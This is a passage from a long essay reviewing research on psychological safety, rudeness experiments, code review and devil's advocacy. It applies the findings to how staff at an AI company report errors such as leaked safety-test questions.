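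The survey also asked about learning behaviour, such as testing assumptions and discussing disagreements as a group. The outside managers rated performance, including whether the team often made critical quality errors. The main results were:

- Each extra point of psychological safety went with 0.76 points more learning behaviour by the team's own account. By the outside managers' account, on a five-point scale, the figure was 0.46.
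- Each extra point of self-reported learning behaviour went with 0.80 points more performance, as the outside managers rated it.
- Each extra point of psychological safety went with 0.67 points more performance. With learning behaviour in the same regression, this fell to 0.25, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the coefficient for learning behaviour was 0.60.

One would expect this pattern if psychological safety improved performance mainly by getting people to learn. Multiplying the two steps gives 0.76 × 0.60, or about 0.46 points, roughly two thirds of the 0.67. But everyone answered at about the same time, so the causation might run the other way. A team with satisfied customers has less to blame anyone for, so its members may feel safer. Edmondson says her design could not demonstrate causality.

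There is also some support here for the view that power and incentives matter most. Edmondson tested leader coaching and practical support (information, training, expert help and rewards for good work) together as predictors of psychological safety. Only practical support was clearly significant, although coaching came close. Some of what looks like a kind atmosphere may therefore come from having enough resources to do the job.

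In Edmondson's interviews, members of the "Stain Team", which stained furniture parts, described how they responded when the next group on the line complained about drips. They used to look for something wrong with the complainers' own work, but now they said thanks and fixed the drips. One member explained that they had come to believe the complainers wanted a better product and weren't trying to put the team down. Telling people they left drips on the edge is fairly direct criticism, and it worked once the team trusted the motive behind it.

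When members of the same team were unsure about a part, they asked people outside the team whether they saw a problem, without saying what worried them. This was a good way to find errors. A researcher who suspects that a safety test is flawed could do the same, and nobody would need to be brave or blunt.

By contrast, a member of the company's publications team complained that the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well." The team asked few questions, and members said they got no honest feedback. Nobody in these excerpts describes the leader shouting.

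### What larger reviews found

*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. The table gives the paper's average correlations with psychological safety, adjusted for imprecise questionnaires.

| Outcome | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Information sharing | 0.52 | 0.50 |
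| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Voice | 0.31 | Too few studies |

Voice is the closest of these to reporting an error, and it has the weakest correlation, at 0.31. If people were split into a half who feel safer and a half who feel less safe, about 60% of the safer half would speak up more than the typical person, compared with 40% of the other half. In the first section's worked example, the direct team would catch 32% of its errors if it reported 60% of them, and the hostile team would catch 18% if it reported 40%. This is only an illustration, partly because Frazier and colleagues define voice as suggesting improvements, and people find it harder to report a harmful practice. Research that measures silence separately suggests that feeling unsafe better explains why people hold back, while having autonomy better explains why they offer ideas.

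The correlations are probably too high. Only 13% of them used different sources for the two measurements, such as an employee rating safety and a supervisor rating performance. In the rest, one person's mood or general opinion of the workplace could have influenced both answers. Only 35% used measurements taken at different times. Correlations were 27% higher when the two measurements shared both source and time than when they shared neither.

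The link between psychological safety and performance is the least certain result. Among individuals, the correlation was 0.40 when someone judged the performance and 0.07 when researchers used an objective measure, such as course results. It was 0.54 in published studies and 0.19 in unpublished ones, which suggests that disappointing results often went unpublished.

The most relevant result on harsh treatment is that, in groups, good relations with the leader had a correlation of 0.44 with psychological safety when the same people rated both, and 0.15 when different people did. Frazier and colleagues note that the lower figure may be an underestimate, because people are affected by how they perceive the leader. An outside observer might see a department head's brisk manner as efficient while the team sees it as contempt. Still, a company that relies on its staff's impressions of a leader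 could easily overestimate how much difference the leader makes.

A newer review, *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* (Liu and colleagues, 2024), examined the questionnaires used in 217 studies with data from more than 500,000 people. All 217 studies relied on self-reports, and none observed behaviour. More than half used Edmondson's scale, which the reviewers rated the least rigorous of the five named measures they compared. They found very little evidence on whether the scales give stable results over time or predict the outcomes they should.

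Nearly all of this work measures how safe people feel rather than tone. Tone may influence that feeling, along with job security, resources and past experience. None of the results above comes from an experiment that gave some teams a harsh leader and others a gentle one. There are experiments on rudeness, but they mostly test how well people think and work afterwards.

### Silence under a mild boss

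Even if harshness silences people, removing it may not be enough to make them speak. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, carried out four studies of beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. In interviews at a large corporation, they found that such beliefs made people reluctant to offer even suggestions that would help the company. People take these beliefs for granted and seldom check them. *Implicit voice theories* (2012), on the blog From the pages, names five, which in plain words are roughly:

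1. The boss will take criticism of a piece of work personally.
2. You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
3. You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
4. You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of other people.
5. Speaking up will harm your career.

A researcher at an AI company who notices that three of a test's 200 questions look familiar might delay reporting it without ever feeling threatened. They might decide to check the other 197 questions first, wait to speak privately with the department head, and not tell the release committee. The company could release the model before they finish checking. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes a study as saying that people may experience their reluctance "as a sense of inappropriateness" and not as intense fear. If so, a survey that asks whether they are afraid could miss it.

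The belief that managers punish people for reporting errors can last because staying silent provides no evidence against it. Suppose a new researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the department head punishes half of all bad news, and a 50% chance that the head never punishes any. If the researcher reports five problems and nothing bad happens, the chance that the head punishes bad news falls to about 3%, because a head who punished half of it would let all five reports pass only one time in 32. If the researcher reports nothing, the chance stays at 50%, even if the head never punishes anyone.

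In *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, Glassenberg (2012) describes people as learning these beliefs about speaking up from their dealings with authority. Staff may therefore stay quiet under a gentle manager because of how an earlier manager, a parent or a teacher treated them. Being pleasant therefore seems inadequate on its own. The head probably also has to ask for specific doubts, as Bohr did with Feynman, and accept half-formed ones. Asking "What would you check if you had another week?" lets someone mention three odd questions without claiming to have proved anything.

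But the current workplace must matter as well. In the furniture company Edmondson studied, about 39% of the variation in individuals' psychological safety scores was between teams. Unless the teams happened to recruit different kinds of people, that is hard to explain without local differences in leadership, resources or how members treat one another. Personal history could still account for much of the remaining variation.

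### Whether a team can be too safe

The best-known challenge to psychological safety comes from Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023), in *The limits of psychological safety*. They argue that moderate levels are associated with better performance of normal duties, but that performance declines at high levels. Their explanation is that people who feel free to experiment and discuss everything may be distracted from routine work. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The downside of psychological safety in the workplace*, Cappelli gives the example of a nurse, who should give medicine in exactly the same way every time.

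They tested this in five studies with a wide range of subjects:

- 474 employees of 11 knowledge-based companies, rated by their supervisors;
- 301 nurses in one hospital, using their appraisals;
- 365 employees in a biomedical start-up setting, again rated by supervisors;
- 82 work units, whose supervisors rated their proficiency;
- a retail chain, using 800 yearly records of shops' sales per hour and of service as judged by secret shoppers.

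They also report that collective accountability, in which members hold one another responsible for results, can prevent the decline.

Psych Safety, which publishes material for people who promote the idea, disputes that the data show a decline. Its review of *The Limits of Psychological Safety* makes a statistical objection that is easier to follow with a simple curve:

performance = a + b × safety + c × safety²

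For performance to rise and then fall, c must be negative, and the peak, at −b/2c, must lie within the range of the data. According to the review, the estimate of c was positive for six of the seven outcomes, so those curves bend upwards. Eldor and colleagues relied mainly on a more flexible method that plots the slope of the curve at each level of safety. If the slope shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, performance is still improving, only more slowly. Extra safety does harm only where the slope is below zero. In the three studies that report where the slope fell below zero, this happened at or above the 97th percentile of safety. In a company with 40 teams, that would be roughly the single safest team. The review adds that the paper reports no test of whether these small downturns could be due to chance.

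The reviewers have an obvious interest in defending psychological safety, but their objections are specific and anyone with the paper can check them. They also concede that the retail study is more persuasive. Its outcome data came from outside the shops, and where accountability was low, greater psychological safety was associated with worse service and lower sales. They conclude that the paper neither establishes nor rules out a decline at high levels of psychological safety.

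Higgins and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations?*, provide stronger evidence for a similar worry because they followed organisations over time. They used more than 170,000 survey responses from teachers at 545 New York City schools, collected in three yearly waves. Schools with more psychological safety were less likely to meet their federal performance target, while schools where teachers felt more accountable were more likely to. Schools with relatively low safety and relatively high accountability had the best results. This surprised Higgins and colleagues, who suggest that without accountability a comfortable school can become a place for complaining instead of improving.

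The study compares moderate safety with high safety, since the "low" schools still scored 2.6 on a four-point scale. It therefore doesn't show that frightened teachers do better. Teachers also work mostly alone in their classrooms, so they have fewer chances to catch one another's mistakes than people who build and review a safety test together. The target depended on pupils' test results, so a school could meet it while its staff kept quiet about all sorts of problems.

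Neither study measured whether people reported errors, and high psychological safety could reduce sales per hour while still improving error reporting. Much of the work of judging an AI system is more like designing a new product than serving in a shop, but some of it is routine. A company wants staff to run a release checklist the same way every time, and might reasonably worry about a team that felt free to improvise.

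Cappelli thinks the case for psychological safety is narrower than most people expect, and that a culture of "no bad ideas" can lead employees to think poor work has no consequences. But this is not an argument for a harsh tone. Speaking to Fortune in 2023 about people being mocked or made to feel bad personally, he said, "It's hard to make an argument that that's ever a good thing."

### Safe teams that cheat

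People who feel safe enough to admit a mistake may also feel safe enough to suggest covering it up. In *Thick as Thieves*, Pearsall and Ellis (2011) studied unethical decisions by 126 teams. Teams whose members judged actions by their results (a "utilitarian" outlook) made more of these decisions than teams whose members judged actions by rules and principles (a "formalistic" outlook). Frazier and colleagues report that the utilitarian teams were more likely to cheat when psychological safety was high. This finding concerns safety combined with a utilitarian outlook, so it does not show that safe teams in general are dishonest.

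It makes sense that psychological safety would make cheating easier. Somebody has to propose cheating, which is socially risky because the others may be shocked. A team that never punishes awkward suggestions removes that risk, along with the risk of asking a stupid question. At an AI company, a team might persuade itself to ignore the 40 leaked questions because a delay would help a less careful competitor. In a very trusting team, someone could say this aloud and find that everyone agrees.

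The study looked at low-stakes academic cheating, so, as the British Psychological Society notes, its findings may not carry over to other situations. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Fostering Ethical Conduct Through Psychological Safety* describes research that points the other way, in which people with lower psychological safety saw more unethical behaviour at work but were less likely to report it through effective channels. Perhaps fear prevents some misconduct within a team but also hides misconduct from everyone else. A company could deal with this by having people from outside the team check its results, which would be useful whatever the team's atmosphere.

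### When disagreement helps a team

Speaking up is only useful if the disagreement that follows improves the decision. *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (De Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) combined 116 studies of 8,880 groups. Relationship conflict (personal friction) was associated with worse results, while task conflict (disagreement about the work) was not strongly related to performance overall.

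The effects varied widely around this average, however. Task conflict looked more helpful where it overlapped less with relationship conflict, among top managers, and when researchers measured financial results or decision quality instead of overall performance. It might help in a meeting about whether to release a model, provided that people can argue about the test without getting personal.

Bradley and colleagues (2012), in *Reaping the Benefits of Task Conflict in Teams*, tested whether psychological safety makes this easier. In 117 project teams, task conflict went with better performance when psychological safety was high. Statistically, this is an interaction, in which the effect of one thing depends on the level of another:

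effect of one more point of task conflict = b + d × psychological safety

If b were −0.6 and d were 0.15 (invented numbers), an extra point of conflict would lower performance by 0.15 in a team with a safety score of 3 and raise it by 0.3 in a team with a score of 6.

This result weakens the case for tolerating harshness to increase disagreement, because if harshness lowers psychological safety, it could produce more conflict while making that conflict less useful. It equally weakens the case for avoiding disagreement to protect the atmosphere, because a safe team that never argues loses the benefit of disagreement. But surveys of task conflict usually measure how much people disagree, not how they express it. The safer teams might have argued more gently, or they might have argued just as fiercely and taken it less personally. A department head would need to know which before deciding whether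 to interrupt a heated review.

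## Whether harsh criticism impairs the people who receive it

Harsh criticism could make the person who receives it think less clearly, even in a team where everyone reports errors. This effect is easier to test than whether harsh criticism stops people from speaking up, because experimenters can randomly assign people to receive rude treatment. Most such experiments found that rudeness made people perform worse, but few of the insults pointed out an actual mistake.

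### Destructive criticism of people's work

The psychologist Robert Baron ran the experiments that come closest to an ordinary bad review, reported in *Negative effects of destructive criticism* (1988). In the first, 83 undergraduates received either constructive or destructive criticism of their work. The constructive kind was specific and considerate, and didn't blame a poor result on the student's own failings. The destructive kind was vague and inconsiderate, with remarks such as "I wasn't impressed at all. The whole thing needs to be fixed", and hinted that the student hadn't tried or had no talent. Students who received destructive criticism reported more anger and tension, and said they would be more likely to resist the critic in future disagreements.

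In the second experiment, with 106 undergraduates, those who received destructive criticism set themselves lower goals on two further tasks and were less confident of doing them well than those who received constructive criticism or no criticism. A later online study of 93 students also found that destructive feedback lowered their confidence, regardless of how well they had done.

Baron changed several things at once, so the students may have been discouraged by the critic's contempt or by not being told what to fix. "The whole thing needs to be fixed" is blunt, but it doesn't identify any specific error. A contemptuous reviewer who lists the 40 leaked questions in a safety test gives the author much more to work with, and Baron's experiments don't show how that author would respond.

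Surveys of employees have the same problem, because someone who still resents a critic is not well placed to judge how much the criticism affected their work. *When Feedback Crosses the Line* (Zhao, Dunkailo and colleagues, 2026) collected accounts of destructive criticism from 402 full-time American employees, who described character attacks, public shaming and judgment without guidance. They linked this criticism to lasting emotional damage, worse performance and people leaving. Their accounts are a good guide to what people find destructive, but a less reliable guide to how much it affects their work.

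### Rudeness in medical simulations

Medical researchers have run the best-known experiments on rudeness. *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (Riskin, Erez and colleagues, 2015) describes a randomised trial with 24 teams from neonatal intensive care units in four Israeli hospitals. Each team of one doctor and two nurses treated a mannequin representing a premature baby with a dangerous bowel disease, and believed that a visiting American expert was watching by webcam.

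Before 13 of the teams began, the expert told them by telephone that he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel". Ten minutes into the exercise, he added that medical staff like those he had observed there "wouldn't last a week" in his department, and that he hoped he wouldn't get sick during his visit. The other 11 teams heard neutral comments. The expert was an actor, and the experimenters had recorded both messages in advance.

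Three judges, who didn't know which teams the expert had insulted, scored each person from 1 to 5. Diagnosis scores averaged 3.18 in the neutral teams and 2.65 in the insulted teams, and procedure scores averaged 3.26 in the neutral teams and 2.77 in the insulted teams. Both gaps are about 0.7 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, roughly three quarters of the people in the neutral teams would have outscored the average person in the insulted teams.

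The gap varied a lot between tasks, as some of the judges' 18 ratings illustrate:

| Task | Neutral teams | Insulted teams |
|---|---|---|
| Suspecting an infection | 3.13 | 3.06 |
| Recognising respiratory distress | 3.39 | 3.20 |
| Checking the position of the breathing tube | 3.56 | 2.85 |
| Recognising shock | 2.88 | 2.08 |
| Recognising fluid pressing on the heart | 3.18 | 2.15 |

The largest gap was in the rating for fluid pressing on the heart, a complication that appeared in the second half of the exercise, after the teams had already diagnosed something else. The insults may have made it harder for them to change their minds, but one of the 18 ratings had to show the largest gap, and it could be chance that it was this one.

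Some of the statistics make the result look stronger than it is. The main tests treat the 72 participants as independent, but the three members of each team cared for the same baby. If teammates' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the 72 people would provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. Riskin and colleagues write that rudeness explained 52% of the variation in diagnosis, and compare this with 23% for the effect of chronic sleep loss on doctors' performance. But the 52% comes from a model that also includes how well people shared information and asked for help, which would affect a diagnosis whether or not anyone had been rude. Rudeness alone explained 10% of the variation in diagnosis and 11% in procedures.

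GeriPal, a blog about care for older patients, asked whether rudeness or something else in the expert's remarks caused the harm in the trial. For example, people might do worse because a famous observer expects little of them. In that case, department heads would still have a reason not to announce low expectations, but we would learn less from the trial about tone.

The more important limitation for error correction is that the experimenters deliberately wrote insults that did not refer to the teams' work. The trial therefore measures the harm done by hostility that comes with no useful information, whereas a harsh review of a flawed test normally contains some. Estimating the net effect of such a review would require subtracting this harm from the benefit of learning about the flaw.

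In a second trial, researchers at three American medical centres randomly assigned 76 trainee anaesthetists to work with a courteous or an impatient surgeon, played by an actor. They could use the recordings of 67 trainees. During a simulated keyhole operation, the patient began to bleed where nobody could see it. The impatient surgeon was rude but didn't swear, scream or physically intimidate anyone, and five experienced anaesthetists agreed beforehand that trainees were very likely to meet such behaviour in practice.

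Of the trainees with the courteous surgeon, 91% performed at the expected level, compared with 64% of those with the impatient one. The second group were less likely to diagnose the bleeding and scored lower for vigilance, communication and teamwork. The assessors didn't know the purpose of the study, but they could presumably hear how the surgeon spoke, which may have affected their ratings.

Most trainees with the impatient surgeon thought the surgeon's behaviour had harmed their performance, yet they rated their performance about as highly as the other group rated theirs. A manager who asks people how well they are working under a harsh boss may therefore get a reassuring answer.

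These trainees also had to tell the surgeon about the problem. Some may have failed to diagnose the bleeding because they couldn't think clearly, and others may have been reluctant to speak to someone so impatient. An AI researcher who has to interrupt an irritable manager on the morning of a release would face both difficulties.

### How rudeness might impair thinking

Riskin and colleagues suggest that rudeness takes up working memory, the limited mental space in which people hold a problem while they analyse it. A doctor who keeps replaying an insult has less left for the patient's symptoms. This explanation comes from earlier psychology experiments, and the trial didn't test it.

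The trial did measure cooperation. The judges rated how well each person shared vital information and how comfortable they seemed asking teammates for help, and insulted teams scored lower on both. Multiplying the estimated effect of rudeness on each habit by that habit's estimated effect on diagnosis gives a rough idea of how much each contributed:

- less sharing of information: 0.51 × 0.47 = 0.24 points
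- less asking for help: 0.38 × 0.32 = 0.12 points
- everything else: 0.17 points

Reduced sharing may account for nearly half of the 0.53-point gap in diagnosis. The contribution from asking for help was statistically significant for procedures but not for diagnosis. This breakdown is less certain than the overall result because the study did not randomly assign people to share more or less. The same judges scored both sharing and diagnosis, so a generally good impression could have raised both scores.

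If the explanation is right, a harsh review could do damage well beyond the conversation itself. Suppose someone who wrote a safety test has just received a contemptuous comment about its questions leaking into the training data. A colleague on another team knows exactly what is in that data, and asking them would take five minutes. The person who wrote the test may try to work it out alone instead, to avoid looking foolish again.

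Strong emotion may also make people cling to their first idea. *Trapped by a First Hypothesis* (Cooper, Giordano and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments on anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on one piece of information, often the first. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Outsized Impacts of Rudeness in the Workplace* (2021) describes one of them. Trainee anaesthetists treated a simulated patient who, the scenario suggested, might be allergic to a drug. Before they started, half of them saw a senior doctor walk in and yell at their instructor for missing a meeting. When the patient deteriorated, these trainees were more likely to diagnose allergic shock, although the patient was bleeding internally.

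The other experiments found the same tendency in medical students' diagnoses, a standard anchoring task and a negotiation. Cooper and colleagues attribute it to irritability and distress, which predicted anchoring and were higher after rudeness.

The trainees in this experiment only watched someone else get shouted at. A department head who harshly criticises one researcher at a group meeting may therefore impair everyone in the room, including those who approve of the criticism. *The Effects of Rudeness on NICU Medical Teams* also cites earlier research in which onlookers performed worse and had more aggressive thoughts.

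Anchoring on an early explanation matters a great deal when people are looking for errors. Suppose a model behaves strangely in a safety test, and someone says early on that the cause is probably a bug in the testing software. That is often true, but a team that has just sat through a shouting match might spend the afternoon looking only for the bug, while a calm team would check other explanations too.

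According to Carnegie Mellon University, people can protect themselves from the effects of rudeness by imagining how the problem looks to somebody else, or by listing the information they need before they decide. Both steps would be easy to add to a release review and useful even when everyone is polite.

### Weaker results and null results

The evidence is less consistent in some of the other trials. In *The effects of rudeness, experience, and perspective-taking on challenging premature closure*, Avesar, Erez and colleagues studied whether doctors challenge a colleague's mistake, which is close to error correction. In 41 simulations in a children's intensive care unit, a doctor took over a patient from a colleague who passed on the wrong diagnosis, either neutrally or rudely. After a neutral handover, 71% challenged the diagnosis, compared with 55% after a rude one, but the difference was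 not statistically significant.

This result is only weak evidence that rudeness is harmless. By a rough calculation, it is compatible with any effect of rudeness from a 13-percentage-point rise in the proportion of challenges to a 45-point fall. If the true difference were the 16 points observed, a study of this size would detect it less than one time in five.

Experience made a bigger difference. Only 31% of the least experienced doctors challenged the diagnosis, compared with 86% and 82% in the two more senior groups. In the least experienced group, four of eight doctors challenged it after a neutral handover and one of eight did after a rude one. These numbers are far too small to establish anything, but it would make sense if rudeness did the most harm to people who were already unsure of themselves. A senior researcher who says that harsh reviews never did them any harm may be right,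 but their experience may be a poor guide to how a new colleague will react.

*Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing* reports a trial in which an actor was briefly rude to some of 58 nurses before they practised resuscitation in small teams. Overall scores for resuscitation, teamwork and thinking didn't differ significantly between the groups. However, 66% of the teams exposed to rudeness made a major error by giving two shocks, and none of the other teams did. Comparing many separate actions will produce some large differences by chance, so the trial should be repeated before anyone relies on this result.

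*Rudeness and Medical Team Performance* (2017), a follow-up to the first Israeli trial, tested 39 neonatal teams, with a rude mother in place of the expert. It also tested two remedies. JournalFeed, which summarises medical research, reports that a computer game played beforehand, designed to make mildly angry faces seem less threatening, prevented most of the harm. A narrative exercise after the rudeness did not improve teamwork. This gives some support to the idea behind Crocker's rules that people can prepare themselves for rudeness, although playing a training game differs from announcing that one won't take offence.

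Amir Erez of the University of Florida co-wrote both neonatal trials, the anchoring experiments and the study of wrong diagnoses. The university describes the anchoring paper as the fourth in a series by Erez and his students on rudeness and medical performance. How one group designs experiments could therefore affect much of the evidence, and the American anaesthesia trial is valuable partly because other researchers ran it.

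In that trial, the anaesthesia trainees' success rate was about 30% lower with the rude surgeon. The direct and respectful team in the first section's invented example caught 38% of its errors. Suppose harshness reduced the share of that team's reports that were acted on by the same proportion, from 60% to 42%. The team would then catch 26% of its errors, even if nobody became less willing to report them. That is a serious loss, but still slightly better than the soft team's 24%.

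The loss at an AI company could well be smaller, because the doctors and nurses had only minutes to act, while someone who wrote a safety test can often calm down and reread the comment the next day. The experiments did not examine what happens after a night's sleep, or after years of working with someone who is rude every week, which could be much worse.

### Bad news without rudeness

In a 1996 review of earlier studies, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, Kluger and DeNisi found that telling people how they are doing improves their performance on average but lowers it in more than a third of cases. People sometimes cite that figure against harsh criticism, but it doesn't show that criticism itself impairs people. It covers praise as well as criticism, and they found no evidence that information about failure and information about success have different effects on average.

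Researchers have found that feedback works best when it directs attention to the task and how far the work falls short of the standard, without drawing attention to the self. An author who reads "Forty of the 200 questions are in the training data" keeps thinking about the test, while one who reads "A first-year student would have checked" thinks about whether they are any good at their job. On this account, praise can also backfire. An author who is told they are brilliant may start thinking about staying brilliant, which makes it harder to find errors in their own test.

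Negative feedback can even improve performance. *Effects of feedback sign and credibility on goal setting and task performance* reports an experiment in which people who received negative feedback performed better than those who received positive feedback. They did better still, and set themselves higher goals, when the negative feedback was more credible. A reviewer who wants to have more effect should therefore probably add evidence rather than make the comment sound angrier, since anger adds nothing to its credibility.

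In two studies of negative feedback from supervisors, people accepted criticism more readily when the supervisor treated them fairly, because they were less likely to put the criticism down to the supervisor's character. Someone who explains criticism that way has a reason to ignore its content.

### Angry basketball coaches

The best evidence that harshness can help comes from sport. Staw, DeCelles and de Goey (2019), in *Leadership in the Locker Room*, analysed recordings of 304 half-time talks by the coaches of 23 high school and college basketball teams in California. Research assistants who knew basketball rated how much unpleasant emotion, such as anger or disappointment, the coach displayed in each talk, from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with the team's second-half score relative to its opponent's, allowing for the half-time score and both teams' records.

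Teams tended to do better as talks became more unpleasant, up to a point, and then did worse. Researchers have looked for the same inverted U in the effects of psychological safety. Staw and colleagues explain it with a theory that anger has two thresholds. If a leader hides displeasure, the team may not realise that anything is wrong. If the leader expresses it too strongly, the team's attention shifts from the problem to the leader.

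This theory fits both what supporters of blunt criticism say about vague hints and what their opponents say about abuse. Pleasantness didn't help the coaches either, as teams did worse the more of it their coaches displayed.

It's hard to say where the peak is, however, because the estimates conflict. Staw and colleagues put it at 4.11, far above the average talk's score of 1.88, which would mean that nearly all of these coaches were too nice. But they also estimate that the curve was already sloping downwards at about 2.5, which is impossible for a curve of this shape if it peaks at 4.11. Neither that slope nor the upward slope at about 1.3 was statistically significant.

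A further analysis split the talks into milder and harsher groups. Among the milder talks, each extra point of unpleasantness was associated with scoring about 7 more points relative to the opponent. Among the harsher talks, it was associated with scoring about 24 fewer. That decrease is twice the standard deviation of second-half results, so the estimate probably depends on a small number of very unpleasant talks. Staw and colleagues suggest that the pattern may hold only at extremely low and high intensity.

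The coaches' unpleasantness also wasn't randomly assigned. A coach may be angrier because they believe the team is much better than its first-half score, and the team may then recover because it is much better. Controlling for the half-time score and the season's results removes only part of this problem.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 283 people who had played sport at high school or college. Each heard the first 75 seconds of a mild, a moderate or a harsh talk by the same coach, imagined being on the team, and said how hard the team would try in the second half. Participants expected clearly less effort after the harsh talk than after the moderate one. They expected slightly more effort after the moderate talk than after the mild one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The moderate talk did make people more likely to say the team needed to change its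 approach and knew what to do. The harsh talk was only about one standard deviation more unpleasant than average, so the experiment suggests that harm starts well below 4.11.

Even if we accept the inverted U, harshness is more likely to help in a half-time talk than in a code review. Everybody can see the score, so nobody doubts that there is a problem. Players can partly fix it by trying harder, and the talk has to work for only half a game. Trying harder might also help a safety team that has been careless about checking its test questions, but it helps less when the team has misunderstood what the test measures.

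Peter de Goey, one of the three researchers, thinks a manager with a weekend deadline could sometimes tell people to get on with it. But he warns in DW's *How negativity motivates players*, "Make sure you don't do it every time."

### Managers who are challenged

The recipients of harsh treatment discussed so far have mostly been subordinates. Managers receive criticism too, and their reactions matter more because they can decide whether to fix the error and what happens to the person who reported it.

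Ethan Burris examined these reactions in one field study and two experiments, reported in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012). As the Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* explains, the studies distinguish challenging voice, which aims to change an accepted policy or practice, from supportive voice, which defends an existing one. The first study used data from the managers of 281 restaurants and those managers' supervisors.

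Managers gave lower performance ratings to employees who spoke up in more challenging ways than to those who spoke up in support, and were less willing to endorse the challengers' ideas. The challengers seemed less loyal and more threatening, which helped to explain the difference. In a restaurant, the challengers might really have been worse at their jobs or had worse ideas, but the experiments make this less likely to explain the whole pattern.

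This complicates both sides of the argument about tone. Burris compared challenge with support, which differ mainly in content, so managers may penalise polite challengers too. At an AI company, an employee who says that the safety test is fine could get a better appraisal than one who finds that its questions have leaked. But if managers react badly because they feel threatened, a gentler tone may help by reducing the threat, even if it can't remove it.

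Research described by the University of Notre Dame found that employees who felt close to their leaders did not raise more concerns, and that leaders were no more receptive to them. The researchers had expected both effects. A department head who relies on being on good terms with everyone may still hear about few problems, and may take those few no better than a colder manager would.

Managers can learn how they react to objections by looking at their own records. A department head could list the last twenty objections to a release, who made them, whether the objections were right, and how those people did at their next appraisal. Any penalty for being right would then be fairly easy to see, and the records would be harder to dismiss than survey results.

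### Written technical criticism

Among the practices researchers have studied at scale, code review, in which programmers check one another's changes before accepting them, is probably the closest to criticism inside an AI company. Reviewers usually comment in writing, their criticism concerns specific faults, and they can often block the change.

The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, is famous for harsh review. Earlier research had found that its maintainers reject more than two thirds of proposed changes, often in harsh language even when the reasons are purely technical. *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon* (Ferreira, Cheng and Adams, 2021) analysed 1,545 e-mails about rejected changes from the developers' mailing list. The study was designed to describe uncivil discussions and identify their causes and consequences, not to count the faults that reviewers found.

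The success of Linux doesn't settle whether harsh review works, though its admirers sometimes cite it as evidence. Linux also has many skilled contributors and users who report faults, and nobody can run a second Linux with politer maintainers for comparison. A sample of rejected changes can't settle the question either, because it leaves out cases where a harsh review led someone to improve a change that the maintainers then accepted.

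Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2020) studied "pushback" at Google by combining a survey of 1,317 developers with records of their code reviews. *Using research to make code review more equitable* (Murphy-Hill, 2022) defines pushback as the perception of unnecessary interpersonal conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change. Developers seldom experienced it, but it had bad consequences when they did. Using the records, the researchers could identify most of the reviews in which authors felt pushback, but they also flagged many in which authors felt none.

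The word "unnecessary" limits what we can learn from this. If a reviewer argued hard about a serious fault and the author later agreed that the argument was justified, the author may not have counted it as unnecessary pushback. So the study, which had a different purpose, can't show whether intense reviews catch more faults.

In *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022) found that the amount of pushback varied with the code author's gender, race or ethnicity, and age. They estimate that the extra pushback takes up more than 1,000 engineer hours a day at Google, equivalent to about 125 people working full time. If the groups' code was equally good, some of this pushback was a response to the author and had little to do with faults in the code. We would need to know what the reviewers found in those hours before calling all of them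 wasted.

HASEL, a software engineering laboratory at the University of Auckland, and Murphy-Hill used an anonymous questionnaire to ask developers to imagine how they would react to constructive and destructive review comments. The questionnaire measures reactions more directly, but developers may react differently to a real comment on code they spent a week writing.

Silbiger and Stubler (2019), in *Unprofessional peer reviews disproportionately harm underrepresented groups in STEM*, surveyed scientists about unprofessional comments from peer reviewers. Different groups received them about equally often, but, as the title indicates, the harm fell more heavily on underrepresented groups. The survey asked respondents how they thought the comments had affected their confidence in their scientific ability, their productivity and their careers, but did not examine whether the reviewers had found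 real errors. *Quantifying professionalism in peer review* points out that the survey's 1,106 respondents chose to take part, so people with a bad experience to report may be overrepresented. It also notes that there is little evidence that peer review improves papers.

None of these studies of written criticism was designed to measure how many defects reviewers found or authors fixed. They give good reason to think that hostile reviews upset people and use up time, but all their findings are compatible with the view that hostility is worth it because it catches more errors.

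An AI company could test whether harsh wording affects how many faults authors fix, without asking anyone to be rude. An editor or a language model could soften a random half of the harsh review comments that staff already write, keeping every factual point, and the company could count how many faults the authors fix within a week. If authors fix 60% of faults after one kind of comment and 70% after the other, about 350 comments of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

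## Whether assigning someone to argue against a plan finds errors

A company that can't rely on its staff to volunteer objections can assign someone to raise them. The Catholic Church did this in 1587, when it appointed a devil's advocate to argue against each proposed saint. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the advocate might claim that every miracle attributed to the candidate was a fraud. Because the critic is doing an assigned job, objecting takes less courage and gives less offence. In laboratory experiments, groups with an appointed critic have mostly made better decisions than groups without one. However, sincere opponents seem to improve decisions more, and an appointed critic's tone affects the results.

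### How the procedure works

For a decision about releasing an AI model, devil's advocacy would go roughly like this:

1. The team writes down its recommendation, such as releasing on Friday, and the assumptions behind it.
2. The appointed critic attacks the assumptions without proposing another plan. For example, the critic might ask how anyone knows that the safety test's questions are new to the model.
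3. The team answers or changes its recommendation, and the critic attacks the new version.
4. The group makes its decision using the assumptions that have survived.

Dialectical inquiry goes a step further than devil's advocacy by proposing a countersolution, according to Macmillan's *Resist Groupthink*, a textbook extract. A second person or subgroup reverses the team's assumptions and works out a complete plan that would be best if the reversed versions were true, such as delaying for two weeks and then releasing the model to a hundred customers. The two sides debate, and the group bases its decision on the assumptions it still accepts.

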